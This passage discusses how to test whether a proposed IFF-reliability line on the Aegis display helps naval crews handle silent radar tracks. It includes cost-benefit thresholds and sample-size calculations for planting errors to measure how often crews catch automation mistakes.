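The crew of the Gettysburg could not tell a missile from a friendly jet whose IFF reply was lost. Suppose the Navy considered adding a line to the Aegis display such as "IFF: replies from 26 of the last 50 known friendly aircraft". The ship could calculate this from aircraft it had already identified another way, such as over a data link. If that link was also down, the display would have to mark the figure as out of date.

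Half the teams in the test would have the new line and half would not. All of them would face tracks that did not answer an IFF query, in four situations:

| State of IFF | What the silent track is | Right response | What a wrong response would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Missile | Engage | The team distrusts an aid that works |
| Missing half of friendly replies | Friendly jet | Hold fire and check another way | The team treats silence as proof of an enemy |
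| Missing half of friendly replies | Missile | Check quickly, then engage | The warning has made the team too cautious |
| Missing half, but the new line shows no fault | Friendly jet | Hold fire if other evidence points to a friend | The team trusts the new line too much |

The last situation matters because the new line is also automated and can fail. A team that used to ask its technicians about IFF might stop asking when the screen appears to show the answer.

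The test should also vary what teams believe about the air traffic. Before some scenarios, evaluators would correctly tell teams that friendly jets were still flying, and before others they would wrongly tell them that the jets had all landed. The new line would probably help correctly briefed teams much more than misinformed ones, so an evaluator who tested only correctly briefed teams would overestimate its value to a crew like the Gettysburg's.

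Suppose that when IFF is failing, the new line raises the share of silent friendly jets that teams spare from 50% to 75%. It also raises the share of silent missiles that they wrongly leave alone from 5% to 10%. If the harms are equal and teams would behave the same way at sea, the line does more good than harm when

0.25 × p > 0.05 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/6

where p is the share of silent tracks that are friendly. If 90% of silent tracks are friendly, then in every 200 of them the new line spares 45 more jets and lets through one more missile. If only 10% are friendly, it spares five more jets but lets through nine more missiles. The same display could be a clear improvement near a carrier and a mistake during a mass attack, so the Navy might want crews to be able to hide it, or might pair it with better information about where friendly aircraft are.

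Adding the line also has a smaller drawback. In his 1994 report, Hawley passed on a warning that displays with many windows give operators "keyhole" views and no peripheral vision. Tests should therefore also present teams using the new line with errors unrelated to IFF, to check whether they now miss more of them.

### How many trials rare errors need

Waiting for natural errors would take far too long. If the software mislabels one friendly track in 1,000, a crew would have to watch about 58,000 friendly tracks to encounter 58 errors, and 580,000 if the rate is one in 10,000. Planting errors avoids the wait, but testers still need enough errors to support a conclusion. The table assumes 95% confidence and independent trials.

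| What the evaluator wants to show | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| Crews catch at least 90% of errors | 29, if they miss none |
| Crews catch at least 95% | 59, if they miss none |
| Crews catch at least 99% | 299, if they miss none |
| The catch rate, if it is near 50%, to within 10 points either way | About 96 |
| A rise from 50% to 75% with a new display | About 58 per display, for an 80% chance of detecting it |

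The tests that allow no misses often fail good crews. A crew that catches 95% of errors on average has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer, and also shows which errors crews tend to miss.

Errors faced by the same team are not independent, because a good team will catch more of all of them. If each team faces four errors, and the correlation between a team's results is 0.2, the comparison of two displays needs

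58 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) ≈ 93 errors per display

or about 24 teams per display and 48 in all. The Navy's display trial had eight. Letting every team use both displays, as the Navy did, would reduce the number, though a team that had seen the IFF line might remember to worry about IFF after it was gone.

Wrongful overrides are less common, so measuring them takes more trials. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 correct outputs per display, before any allowance for differences between teams. A test can easily include that many ordinary labels, but not that many real missiles arriving while IFF is failing, because crews would learn to shoot at every silent track. An evaluator with few teams may be able to measure the benefit of the new line well, but any increase in wrongful overrides only roughly.

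Planting errors close together also makes crews more alert than they would be on a real watch, so part of the test should be long, quiet watches, each with a single error at an unpredictable time. If 48 teams each stood one such watch, a catch rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A large drop in the catch rate from the busy scenarios to the quiet ones would still show that crews could recognise an error but had stopped looking for it.

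The evaluator does not need to wait for a crew to shoot down a simulated jet at the natural rate. Engineers can run the software on very large amounts of recorded traffic without a crew, to estimate how often it mislabels friendly aircraft. Combining that rate with the crews' catch rate gives

rate of uncaught errors = rate of machine errors × (1 − catch rate)

If the software mislabels one friendly track in 10,000 and crews catch 75% of the errors, about one friendly track in 40,000 keeps its wrong label. To show directly that the rate is no higher, crews would have to watch about 120,000 friendly tracks without missing an error. Planting errors to measure how many crews catch requires fewer tracks, but it works only if the planted errors resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. Few evaluators would have thought beforehand to test for the ghosts of 2003 or the delayed IFF replies of 2024,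 so each new failure in an exercise or in combat should go into the next test.
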